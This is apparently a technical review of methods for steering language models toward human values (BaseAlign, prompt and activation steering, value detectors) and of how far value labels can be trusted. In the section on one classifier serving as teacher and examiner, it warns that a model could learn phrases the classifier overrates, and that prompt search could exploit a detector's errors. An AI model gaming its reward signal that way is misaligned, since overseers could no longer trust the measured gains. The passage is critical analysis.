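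The target is also the same for every question. Suppose someone asks the British version how long to boil an egg. "Seven minutes" expresses no values, so its distance from the target, measured by absolute differences, is 3.05. To get closer, the reply would have to bring in other people's welfare, the safety of society and perhaps some respect for custom. British people who value benevolence don't do this when they answer such a question.

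Yao and colleagues describe their vectors as showing the relative importance of each value, but they don't mention centring the answers. The British average for conformity is 0.14, which as a target means mild support. But the average over all ten values is 0.26, so the British rate conformity below most other values. Centring would have made the target for conformity negative. Without it, a country whose people rate everything generously gets higher targets for every value.

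An average can also hide large differences within a country. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, mapped about 95,000 respondents of the World Values Survey onto Schwartz's ten values and found five types of people, the largest making up 37% of the total. They attribute the differences between countries mainly to the mix of these types. The average British profile may therefore blend several groups and fit none of them well.

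Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about models. If a chatbot supports security in half of its replies and opposes it in the other half, it has the same average as a chatbot that never mentions security. They therefore compare the whole spread of a model's answers with the spread in each country. Most of the models they tested differed more from the nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries differed from each other. If this also holds for chatbots trained with BaseAlign, moving closer to the British average would not make them resemble a British population.

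It is also unclear whether each model moved towards its own country's target in particular. All three targets have high values for benevolence and universalism and a moderate one for security, so a model that only became safer would approach all of them. By absolute differences, the British target is 0.93 from both the French and Dutch targets, which are 1.24 apart. The trained models are still more than 2.2 from their targets, so the French model might be as close to the Dutch target as to the French one. Yao and colleagues could have checked this by measuring every model against every target, but their table gives only each model's distance from its own.

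One piece of evidence suggests that the target made a difference. The French target puts security slightly above self-direction, while the Dutch target puts self-direction well above security. After training, each model showed the same order as its target, and security rose much less in the Dutch version, as one would expect if the models had followed their targets. Several more pairs of countries and repeated runs would make this evidence convincing.

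### One classifier as teacher and examiner

Another weakness is that the same classifier provided the reward during training and measured every distance in the table of targets. If the model learned to use phrases that the classifier overrates on benevolence and universalism, the reward and the measured closeness to the British target would both rise. The fall from 3.298 to 2.243 therefore shows that PPO raised the reward, but not that the replies became more British, or even more benevolent.

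The same applies to the comparison between the French and Dutch models, and to the main experiment's claim that BaseAlign brought Alpaca closer to the five-value target than RLHF did. RLHF didn't use the value classifier's output as a reward, so BaseAlign should score better on this measure even if its replies were no better.

The measures of harmlessness and helpfulness are more independent, though to different degrees:

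- The OpenAssistant reward model took no part in BaseAlign's training and learned from other data. It is also a DeBERTa model, so it may share some weaknesses with the value classifier, but probably not its particular mistakes about values.
- GPT-4 didn't provide the reward directly, but it wrote most of the labels from which the value classifier learned. If GPT-4 is too easily impressed by solemn warnings, the classifier will have learned this from it, the model will have learned to produce them, and GPT-4 will then approve of the result.
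- The human annotators judged the replies without either program. They are the best evidence in the paper, but there were only 100 items, and the annotators judged harm and helpfulness rather than values.

The claim that BaseAlign makes Alpaca less harmful therefore has some independent support, but the claims about national values have none, because no person or separate program checked which country's values a reply expresses. A small panel of British, French and Dutch readers could have done this by comparing the models' replies to the same everyday questions.

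### Reuse with another classifier

Ye and colleagues tested BaseAlign in 2025 in a different project. They argue that Schwartz's values describe humans and may not suit language models, so they built a new set of five values from text the models wrote: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. To compare the two sets, they used BaseAlign to train a model towards each.

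They replaced the original classifier with a more flexible one that first breaks a reply into short value-laden statements. They also counted weak scores instead of leaving them out, stopped training once the reward levelled off, and derived the target from data instead of choosing it by hand. Higher numbers are better in both columns below.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
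| Original BaseAlign, Schwartz's values | -1.52 | 2.15 |
| Modified BaseAlign, Schwartz's values | -1.40 | 2.13 |
| Modified BaseAlign, the five new values | -1.26 | 2.16 |

BaseAlign thus works about as well for safety with a completely different classifier, which makes it less likely that the original result depended on quirks of the first one. The improvements are harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues changed several things at once and don't report the variation between runs, and the numbers have no natural unit. The five new values may suit chatbots better, but a difference of 0.14 doesn't establish this.

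Their method for finding a target starts from pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. For each value, it looks for the number x that minimises the sum of

|x − score of the preferred reply| − |x − score of the rejected reply|

over all the pairs. The result should be close to the replies that people liked and far from those they disliked. Ye and colleagues say that the target they found for Schwartz's values closely matches the one that Yao and colleagues had chosen by hand. Eight values do agree to within 0.1. But achievement fell from 1 to 0, and hedonism rose from 0 to 1.

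The formula itself can produce such extreme numbers. If preferred replies tend to score even slightly higher than rejected ones all along the scale, each step of x towards 1 lowers the sum, and the best target is 1. A target of 1 for hedonism may mean only that people preferred replies with a little more warmth or fun, but an agent rewarded for closeness to that target is rewarded for making its replies as hedonistic as possible.

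Yao and colleagues had included achievement to preserve the model's capabilities, but with its target set to 0, helpfulness fell only from 2.15 to 2.13. Achievement was probably less important to BaseAlign's helpfulness than they assumed, unless another change, such as the one to hedonism, made up for it.

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift (2025)* trains a language model without a value classifier, using ratings on value surveys as the training signal. It then tests the model on survey questions it hasn't seen and on benchmarks meant to stand in for behaviour. Unlike BaseAlign's distances, these benchmarks address whether a change in measured values carries over to situations where nobody is measuring values.

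## Steering replies with a value detector and no retraining

A model trained with BaseAlign keeps the same target until someone retrains it, and the target applies to harmless and dangerous questions alike. Designers can avoid the first problem, and sometimes the second, by leaving the weights unchanged and using the classifier to choose between possible replies or to work out what to ask for in the prompt.

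The agent that Qiu and colleagues built for the text-adventure game LIGHT is an early case. *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration* (2023), a survey of dialogue systems, describes how it picks an action. The agent first drops the actions that aren't feasible, then ranks the rest with

u(a) = √( Σ (f_v(p) − f_v(a))² )

Here p is the description of the character, a is a possible action or line of dialogue, f_v is the score on value v from a function trained on ValueNet, and the sum runs over the values. The formula gives the straight-line distance between the value vectors of p and a, so the action or line with the smallest u fits the character best.

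Noise is a problem for this method. The BERT version of ValueNet's classifier has a mean squared error of 0.39 per value. If the function were equally inaccurate, an action that truly matched the character on all ten values would appear to be about √3.9, or roughly 2, away from the character's scores, even if those scores were exact. The agent could easily choose a worse action whose errors happened to make it look closer.

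### A score for prompts

*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) uses a value detector to find which prompt makes a chatbot express a chosen value, whatever the conversation is about. The detector is *Valuesnet_DeBERTa_v3* (Harrell, 2024), a 185-million-parameter DeBERTa model trained on ValueNet. It labels a text as supporting a value, opposing it or being neutral. Abbo and Belpaeme count a value as present only if the text supports it, so a reply that attacks benevolence counts the same as one unrelated to it.

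On ValueNet's test set, the detector has a weighted F1, which counts common labels for more, of 0.66. For conformity, the weighted F1 is 0.81 but the macro F1, which counts all labels equally, is only 0.57, so the detector must do well on the most common label and badly on at least one other. This supports the explanation that BERT reached 82% accuracy on conformity by nearly always answering "no".

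The chatbot is Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, an open model without the usual safety training, which Abbo and Belpaeme thought might interfere. It continues 1,000 everyday conversations from the Commonsense-Dialogues dataset. The baseline prompt asks only for a short response. The other prompt names one of ten values and asks for a short response that "aligns with the value", so the chatbot writes ten replies to each conversation, one per value.

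The detector labels the last two turns of the conversation before the bot replies, then the last turn together with the reply. For each value there are four possible outcomes: the reply gains the value (G), retains it (R), loses it (L), or the value is absent both times (N). The prompt's score for the value is

S = G + R − L − 0.5 × N

Absence costs less than loss because some values don't fit some conversations. For benevolence, the detector found the value in 373 of the 1,000 conversations beforehand. With the baseline prompt, 318 of these retained it and 55 lost it. Of the other 627, 261 gained it and 366 did not:

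S = 261 + 318 − 55 − 0.5 × 366 = 341

The worst possible result would be to lose all 373 and gain none, which gives −373 − 0.5 × 627 = −686.5. The best is 1,000. Abbo and Belpaeme rescale the score to run from 0 to 1 between these limits:

(341 + 686.5) / (1,000 + 686.5) = 0.61

The four-way count contains only two independent numbers, since R + L is fixed at 373 and G + N at 627. The losses and absences therefore cancel out of the rescaled score, which reduces to (2R + 1.5G) / (2 × 373 + 1.5 × 627). This is the share of conversations in which the detector finds benevolence afterwards, with those that had it from the start weighted a third more. The unweighted share is 57.9%, close to the score of 0.61.

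| Basic value | Baseline score | Score with value named | Gain | Texts with the value per 1,000, baseline | Same, value named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.39 | 0.85 | +0.46 | 367 | 842 |
| Achievement | 0.57 | 0.93 | +0.37 | 535 | 925 |
| Hedonism | 0.50 | 0.86 | +0.36 | 468 | 847 |
| Security | 0.55 | 0.88 | +0.33 | 529 | 876 |
| Tradition | 0.54 | 0.83 | +0.29 | 511 | 811 |
| Power | 0.64 | 0.87 | +0.22 | 616 | 856 |
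| Benevolence | 0.61 | 0.80 | +0.19 | 579 | 779 |
| Stimulation | 0.69 | 0.83 | +0.14 | 657 | 809 |
| Universalism | 0.81 | 0.93 | +0.12 | 789 | 925 |
| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.54 | +0.10 | 412 | 514 |

The average over the ten values rises from 0.57 to 0.83. Abbo and Belpaeme write that universalism, achievement and security benefited most from the second prompt, but universalism has the second-smallest gain in their table. It started at 0.81 and had little room to rise. They may have meant its final score, which is tied for the highest.

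They attribute the small gain for conformity to its abstract nature, but the detector is at least as likely a cause. If it seldom detects support for conformity in ValueNet, it will also seldom detect it in a chatbot's replies, even obedient ones.

### Expressing a value or repeating its name

The baseline column raises a more basic doubt about whether the detector picks out specific values. Its counts add up to 5,463 detections in 1,000 texts, so the detector finds about five and a half of the ten values in an average text, which is one turn of small talk plus a short reply that was not prompted to express any value. It finds tradition in more than half of the texts. The ValuesML annotators found an average of 0.57 values per sentence of news or politics. A turn and a reply are longer than a sentence, but they are unlikely to express ten times as many values. It seems more likely that the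 detector responds to something general, such as a friendly or positive tone, which ValueNet's labelling of one value per situation would encourage.

Another problem is that the winning prompt names the value and the baseline prompt doesn't. A bot told to align with "security" can easily comply by using "security" or "safe" in its reply. Qiu and colleagues found ValueNet's situations by searching for such words, so the detector may well respond to them. Some of the rise to 0.83 could therefore come from vocabulary, and nobody read the replies to find out how much.

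The simplest check is to delete the value's name and closely related words from every reply and run the detector again. If the score for security fell from 0.88 to near 0.55, the high score came mostly from the word itself. Another check is to write replies that use the word against the value, such as "Forget security, just leave the door open", and see whether the detector labels them as opposed to it. Readers could also guess which of the ten values the bot had received, with the words that give it away blacked out. Since the bot wrote ten replies to each conversation, the detector could also score each reply on the nine values that its prompt did not name. If asking for hedonism raises the tradition score as much as asking for tradition does, the prompt has probably just made the bot more enthusiastic.

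A designer could also leave the value's name out of the prompt. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steers models with two kinds of prompt. One states a value and how strongly to hold it, from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects". The other supplies texts by users whose ratings on the value were consistent between people and language models. If these texts moved a detector's scores as far as the named value did, repetition of the name would be a less likely explanation for the change.

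### Choosing two values for each question

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) make the target depend on both the user and the question. They want a chatbot's advice to reflect the priorities of the person asking for it.

The users' profiles come from 959 Americans who filled in the 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh centre the answers, so a positive number marks a value the person ranks above average. For the tests they picked 152 profiles that differ as much as possible, eight for each of the 19 refined values. The questions come from 1,501 dilemmas that language models wrote, each setting two values from different parts of the circle against each other.

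For every question, a prompted language model rates the relevance of each refined value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies relevance by the value's importance to the user and takes the two highest products as targets. In one of the dilemmas, someone has won a six-month funded residency to document street vendors, but also delivers medication to elderly neighbours and feeds a sister's newborn twins in the evening. The user in the example puts achievement, self-direction and power over resources well above average. With made-up numbers that fit this description, the calculation might look like this:

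| Refined value | Importance to the user | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Self-direction: action | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power: resources | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence: caring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The target values are achievement and self-direction. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that the unsteered model advised the user to stay at home, while every version that considered the user's values recommended the residency.

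This method avoids two faults of BaseAlign's national targets. First, its centred profiles record priorities among values, as Schwartz's theory requires. Second, it doesn't steer the model when a question has no relevant values, so the model can answer "seven minutes" to the question about the egg. Most questions are of this kind. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages to chatbots, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 requests for personal advice, only 23 of which involved a conflict between values.

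The formula doesn't exclude irrelevant values, though. An irrelevant value always gets a product of 0, which is higher than any negative product. If a question concerns only values that the user ranks below average, the two highest products therefore belong to irrelevant values. The program presumably excludes them.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh apply the two target values in three ways. The first is to put them in the prompt with their definitions, along with up to two relevant values that the user ranks low and the model should play down. The second, activation steering, adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state as it writes. They compute the vector from the differences between the model's states on texts that express the value and texts that don't. The third trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each value on pairs of replies. This is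 a limited form of retraining, since the original weights stay frozen and the program can switch the adapter off.

The main test uses Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini rates how strongly each reply expresses the values. The second column gives the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, using only the values relevant to the question. The correlation is 1 if the values are in the same order in both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The last column gives GPT-4o's rating of the reply's logic, from 1 to 5.

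| Version | Rank correlation with profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| User's age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Two targets in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Targets in the prompt and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
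| Targets in the prompt and adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic information is almost useless here, even though designers often use it to stand in for values. The two-target prompt also beat the full profile on Qwen3-8B (0.541 against 0.399) and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.354 against 0.214).

Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this advantage to selecting relevant values and contrasting high priorities with low ones. Their own ablation suggests that the contrast accounts for most of it. When they removed the values to play down, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as with the full profile. (The ablation used a smaller set of replies, which is why the starting figure is 0.363 and not 0.372.) Telling the model which two values to favour seems to help little unless the prompt also lists the values to play down.

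They also find self-enhancement the hardest group to steer towards. For users whose top value is dominance, the best version reaches only 0.41, compared with 0.61 for users who care most about nature. But the unsteered model scores −0.04 for dominance and 0.24 for nature, so steering raises the dominance score by 0.45 and the nature score by 0.37. At least for dominance, the low final score is due more to the model's low starting point than to steering being less effective.

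### What human readers noticed

To guard against the problem with Abbo and Belpaeme's prompt, Poole and Jahanbakhsh forbid the model to name the values and tell the rater to ignore any names that appear. The second precaution is necessary because the model still names values in the printed examples. The reply to the full-profile prompt refers to the user's "strong emphasis on achievement, self-direction, and power resources", and the reply from the best version mentions the user's drive for personal achievement. A reply that paraphrases a value's definition is harder to catch, though the rater is supposed to consider only what the reply recommends and why.

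In one study, 51 participants each read ten replies, half from the unsteered model and half generated with the two-target prompt, and rated how strongly each reply emphasised each of six values on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Values rated | Unsteered | Two targets in the prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two targets | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

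People noticed a change in the intended values and no others, which none of the experiments with BaseAlign or ValueNet's persona reward showed. But the change was small, at 0.19 points (p = 0.031), while the rank correlation nearly tripled for the same pair of versions. The two results are compatible because rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, and a slight shift in emphasis can reorder several at once. A user would probably experience something closer to the 0.19-point change.

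In the middle row, people saw no fall in the other relevant values, even though the ablation indicates that playing down the user's low priorities matters a great deal to the automatic score. That row may mix values the prompt played down with values it left alone, which could hide a fall in some of them.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated at 0.48 with people's ratings of the same values in the same replies. That study did not include the two best versions, activation steering and the adapters, so there is no human evidence for the values they express. In a second study, 52 people gave 549 ratings, and they scored the adapter version 3.88 for logic, while GPT-4o scored it 3.41. The loss of quality may therefore be smaller than the earlier table suggests.

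### Ten turns with a user who disagrees

All these tests stop after one reply. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations in which another language model played the user. In one scenario, the user has a stable job and is considering a more independent one with a less certain income. The model might be steered to favour security, for example, while the simulated user either agrees or argues for independence. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism against power.

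They compare four methods on Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with five runs of each combination:

- A fixed system prompt asks the model to favour the value.
- An adaptive version adds a judge, the language model gpt-oss-20b, which scores every reply from −2 to 2. If a reply leans towards the opposing value, the program inserts a reminder before the next one, worded more firmly for a −2.
- A steering vector pushes the model's internal state towards the value.
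- An adaptive version of the vector pushes less when the state already points the right way.

A probe trained on ValueNet, the 2023 ValueEval arguments and FULCRA measures the outcome. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state instead of its words. It rereads each reply with the steering switched off, and the result is its score for one value minus its score for the opposite value, in standard deviations.

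Without steering, all three models favour universalism over power and self-direction over security. These preferences matter more than the choice of method. When the model and the user pushed towards opposing values, the value the model already favoured prevailed on average in 39 of 48 cases.

The effect can also fade quickly, which is hard to see in averages. With a fixed prompt for self-direction and a user who wanted security, Qwen's first reply scored 2.10 in favour of self-direction. From the second turn on, the score stayed between 0.1 and 0.4. The opening message is the same in every version of a scenario, so the user's pressure only starts with the second message, and a test of the first reply alone would have missed the drop.

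The judge is the part of this system closest to a value detector that guides replies. The table shows how far each model drifted back towards its own preference between the first and tenth turns when the prompt asked for the opposite value. Negative numbers mean the model moved further towards the value in the prompt.

| Value in the prompt, model | User agrees with prompt: fixed | With judge | User opposes prompt: fixed | With judge |
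|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, Qwen3-14B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Power, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.15 | 0.18 | 1.44 | 0.71 |
| Power, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.94 | 0.56 | 1.53 | 0.50 |
| Security, Qwen3-14B | -0.09 | -0.39 | 0.15 | -0.35 |
| Security, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.56 | 0.98 |
| Security, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.35 | 0.30 |

Drift was lower with the judge in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. This includes five of the six comparisons for security, although Liscio and colleagues conclude that the judge did no better than the fixed prompt on self-direction and security. Their conclusion may hold for averages over whole conversations. The judge can't intervene before the first reply, so the two versions should start from about the same point, and less drift means a better position at the end. Even with the judge, most of the models drifted back towards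 their default values.

Steering vectors slid back less but sometimes made the text incoherent. Another language model rated the coherence of the replies from 0 to 100. Qwen scored 83.5 without steering and 25.0 when both the vector and the user pushed towards security. In one conversation, Llama-3.1-70B, under a vector for security, repeated "lack of" hundreds of times. The probe gave this reply +0.87 in favour of self-direction, the same score as the sensible first reply in that conversation. Repetition can also make steering look steady, because scores hardly change from one repetitive reply to the next.

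Liscio and colleagues did no human evaluation and did not check the probe against people's judgements. The probe is weakest on power of the four values in the scenarios, with a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.30 between its scores and the labels. The comparison between prompts and vectors is also not quite fair, because the steering vectors come from the same labelled texts as the probe. A vector that captured a quirk of those texts would push replies towards the same quirk the probe had learned to reward.

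### What a mistake costs

When a classifier serves as a training reward, its random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of replies, while its consistent mistakes change the model's weights. In steering, mistakes don't cancel out, so a random one fully affects the reply a person gets. But the weights stay the same, and the classifier makes a new rating for the next question.

| System | When the classifier acts | What a mistake changes | How long it lasts |
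|---|---|---|---|
| Abbo and Belpaeme | While a developer compares prompts | Which prompt looks better | Until someone changes the prompt |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Before each reply | Which two values the reply favours | One reply |
| Liscio and colleagues (judge) | After each reply | Whether the model gets a reminder | The next reply, and perhaps later ones |

A single wrong relevance score can change the advice a user gets. If the relevance model had given self-direction 0.5 instead of 1 in the residency example, its product would have been 0.65, just below dependability's 0.7. The target values in the prompt would then have been achievement and dependability, and the model might have advised the user to turn the residency down. The mistake may also affect other values. *Steering Geometry* (2026), which tests steering vectors on 20 values, reports that the methods whose vectors best reproduce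 Schwartz's circle also raise values compatible with the target and suppress opposing ones. With such a method, steering toward the wrong value would also raise its neighbours.

Consistent mistakes are worse, even without training. If the relevance model always overlooked tradition in questions about moving house, every traditional user who asked one would get advice that ignored it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test would probably miss this, because it leaves out values rated as having zero relevance, and the same kind of prompted model produces those ratings. A developer can correct the instructions for rating relevance and improve the very next reply, whereas a model trained on a faulty reward has to be retrained.

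If the judge in *Model vs. User* misses a lapse in one reply, it may still catch one in the next. A false alarm is harder to undo because the reminder becomes a separate turn in the conversation, and the model can keep responding to it. Steering vectors and adapters fall between steering and training because developers compute them once from labelled examples. Any errors in those labels affect every reply generated with the vector or adapter until someone switches it off.

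In Abbo and Belpaeme's method, the risk that the detector's mistakes will shape the prompt depends on how many prompts a developer tries. They compared two, both written by hand, so the mistakes could distort the reported gain but had little chance to shape the prompt. They also propose their score as a target for programs that generate and improve prompts automatically. A program that tried thousands of prompts would tend to settle on one whose replies the detector overrates, just as training with the detector as a reward tends to favor such replies. This could happen even though the model's weights stay the same.

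## How far the labels can be trusted

The classifiers behind these systems learned from labels supplied by people or programs that often disagreed with each other. In a separate study, *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts from X (formerly Twitter) express each of the 19 refined values. In another, *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had annotators pick the most prominent of the ten basic values in each of 1,000 short Russian texts.

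| Data | Labellers | Decision | Agreement | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | Crowd workers | Yes, no or unrelated, for one value | Fleiss' kappa 0.48 | All items, including disputed ones |
| ValueEval 2023 | Crowd workers | Yes or no for each of 54 values | Krippendorff's alpha 0.41 | Separate votes, before merging |
| ValueEval 2024 | Trained scholars | Which of 19 values a passage expresses | Krippendorff's alpha 0.55 | Labels before discussion |
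| FULCRA | GPT-4, with different prompts | Support or opposition for 54 value items | About 75%, uncorrected | 200 replies, before human correction |
| Epstein and colleagues | American adults | Strength of 19 values, from 0 to 6 | Rank correlation 0.20 | Posts chosen to include rare values |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Annotators with a written guide | One of ten values | Kappa 0.58 | Texts on which two language models agreed |

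The datasets can't be ranked by raw agreement, because their annotators chose from different numbers of answers. ValueNet's workers agreed 64.9% of the time and the annotators of the Russian texts 62.4%. ValueNet offered three answers and the Russian study ten, so chance alone would have produced about 33% agreement on ValueNet and 10% on the Russian texts. The Russian study therefore has the higher kappa, although its annotators agreed slightly less often.

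Raw agreement can be much higher than agreement corrected for chance. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three annotators judged whether 698 values, rights and duties were relevant to the situations they were paired with. Any two of them agreed 90.3% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.073, because one answer was so common that chance would have produced about 89.5% agreement. FULCRA's 75% is also uncorrected, and it measures GPT-4's agreement with itself. Across five prompts, the same model can repeat a misunderstanding that a second person would have noticed.

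Agreement also depends on which texts are chosen. Chetvergov and colleagues had two language models label 43,165 texts, found that the models agreed on 14,516, and kept the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. People would probably have agreed less on the texts they left out. ValueNet's agreement figure of 0.48 includes the disputed situations that Qiu and colleagues later removed, so agreement on the data they released must be higher.

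### Why annotators disagree

Some annotators are careless, and some understand the instructions differently from the rest. To limit both problems, Epstein and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, trained the others on posts with an obvious value, and turned away anyone who got fewer than two of four test questions right. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was still only 0.20.

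This measure is harsh, as they point out. If two people each give one value a 1 and the other 18 a 0, but pick different values, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree on 17 of the 19. If neither finds any values, the correlation is undefined and the pair drops out of the average, despite agreeing perfectly. The 0.20 is more useful as a baseline for other correlations on the same posts than as a judgment of the annotators.

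Some of the disagreement between raters looks legitimate. One post says that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it found strong concern for all people, and nobody found tradition, but they were divided over humility. One reader may take the post as a reminder to be modest about judging strangers, while another may see only a plea for equal treatment.

A label partly describes the annotator who gave it. Epstein and colleagues could predict some of the differences between annotators from their other answers, which would be impossible if the differences were only careless clicks. They asked every participant 25 extra questions about posts that had divided an earlier group, and used the answers to adjust a model's predictions to that person. The correlation with the person's actual ratings rose from 0.29 to 0.33. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds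 of security, how strongly people held the value also helped to predict whether they would see it in a post.

A vague definition could produce the same pattern, since someone who always counts self-mockery as humility is also predictable. Sharpening the definition and asking again could help distinguish the two explanations, because disagreement caused by vague wording should shrink.

Raters in this study disagreed most about caring, humility and dependability, on which a typical rater's score was 1.5 to 1.6 points away from the average of the other raters. For personal security the difference was 0.4 points, perhaps partly because few posts expressed it. Designers who use the caring label to train a kind chatbot are therefore relying on one of the labels that raters agreed on least.

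A majority vote hides disagreement among annotators. Suppose all five annotators find benevolence in a reply that offers to call an ambulance, and three of the five find it in a reply that tells a user bluntly that he drinks too much. After the vote, both replies get the same label, benevolent, and a classifier trained on these labels learns to score them alike.

The vote is especially misleading if the dissenters have something in common. Republicans in the study were more likely to see self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, humility and concern for nature in a post. Personalizing the model also helped Republicans and men more than others, which suggests that the consensus had fitted them less well. MACE, which merged the 2023 ValueEval votes, may treat a worker with a consistent minority reading as unreliable and give that worker's answers less weight.

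Developers could instead train the classifier on the share of annotators who saw the value, so that the ambulance reply gets 1.0 and the blunt one 0.6. The score would then show how contested a reply is, although a designer might misread 0.6 as weak benevolence. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) treats identifying disagreement over value-laden arguments as a task in itself.

### Most detections of a rare value are wrong

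Even with perfect labels, most detections of a rare value can be wrong. Suppose a value appears in 5% of a chatbot's replies. The classifier has a recall of 60%, and it wrongly flags 5% of the replies that don't express the value (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 replies, 50 express the value, and the classifier flags 30 of them. It also flags an average of 47.5 of the other 950, so 30 of its 77.5 detections are right, or 39%.

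In general, if p is the share of replies with the value, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision depends heavily on how common the value is:

| Share of replies with the value | Correct detections per 1,000 replies | False alarms per 1,000 replies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 25 | 92% |
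| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 39% |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | 11% |
| 0.2% | 1.2 | 49.9 | 2% |

Only four of the 19 refined values appear in at least 5% of the news and manifesto sentences in ValueEval 2024, and humility appears in 0.2%. A precision of about 39% is close to what researchers accept in practice. For example, in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso tuned the thresholds for the highest recall that kept precision at 0.40 or more on the validation data.

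Suppose a bot gets a reward of 1 whenever the classifier detects humility. If the false alarms are random, a humble reply gets 0.6 on average and any other reply gets 0.05. Training still favours humility, but more than half of the rewards go to replies that aren't humble, so the updates are noisy and the bot needs many more samples to learn.

Systematic false alarms are worse. If the classifier mistakes every apology for humility, and apologies make up 5% of the replies that aren't humble, the counts and the precision are the same as before. But every apology now gets a reward of 1, while humble replies still average only 0.6, so training favours apologies. Developers can't detect this from precision alone and would have to read the false alarms.

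The problem is most serious early in training, when the bot produces so few humble replies that false alarms outnumber correct rewards. If the bot learned to be humble in half of its replies, precision would rise to 92%.

### Which values language models confuse

Language models label texts much faster than people do, which is why Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 for FULCRA. Chetvergov and colleagues tested how well 21 models recognise values in Russian texts taken from collections of sensitive topics, inappropriate messages and ethics problems. The reference labels came from GPT-4.1-mini and ValueLlama, a model specialised in values. Each tested model received the names of the ten values, without definitions, and ranked the three that fitted best.

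One model often failed to give a usable answer, so the main analysis covers the other 20. Their first choice matched the reference 68.3% of the time, and the reference was among their top three 89.2% of the time. Gemma-4-26B did best, with its first choice matching 85.9% of the time.

Of the mistakes, 50.9% were confusions between neighbours on the value circle. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong labels 10,000 times, keeping the number of errors on each value and how often the model wrongly gave each label. Only 24.4% of the shuffled mistakes were between neighbours. Eight specific confusions were more common than in the shuffled data and recurred across models. The table shows how often four pairs of values were confused, in each direction.

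| Reference value | Wrong label | Share of texts with the reference value | Share in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Stimulation and hedonism are hard to tell apart, but the other three confusions are mostly in one direction. The models also labelled security as power about four times as often as expected from the shuffling. Chetvergov and colleagues read the 62 texts on which at least half of the models had made the same common mistake. In 23 of them, the models had labelled concern for everyone as care for particular people. In others, they had labelled obedience to a rule by the safety it brings, or mistaken protective measures for a wish to dominate.

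These mistakes would bias a reward. The models recognised universalism in only 47.5% of the texts that expressed it, so a bot trained to promote universalism would go unrewarded for about half of its successes. A bot trained to promote benevolence would be rewarded for arguments about equal rights, which express universalism.

The models also differ in which values they confuse. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism, and SOLAR-10.7B made the opposite mistake on 71% of the hedonism texts. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their mistakes than models from different families, so developers would have to test the exact model they plan to use.

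Some of the confusion may come from the prompt, which gave the model only the names of the values, while the human annotators had definitions and examples. The model might well have interpreted "benevolence" in its broader everyday sense. The study used only this one prompt, so it doesn't show how many mistakes one-sentence definitions would have prevented.

The reference labels also came from language models, but human checks mostly support them. At least one of the two annotators chose the reference label for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. On the texts where both did, the tested models were right 70.6% of the time, only slightly more often than on the full set, and all eight confusions remained. Wrong reference labels therefore can't explain most of the errors.

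### Whether a model beats a human annotator

Poole and Jahanbakhsh use language models to rate values in their replies. They justify this by claiming that such labels agree with the human consensus more than individual annotators do, and cite two papers on ranking social media feeds.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the definitions of the 19 refined values and two worked examples. They tested it on about 4,500 of the posts from *Whose Values?*, each rated by at least four people. On the scale from 0 to 6, GPT-4o's ratings differed from the mean human rating by 0.95 on average, while a single person's ratings differed from the mean of the others by 1.07.

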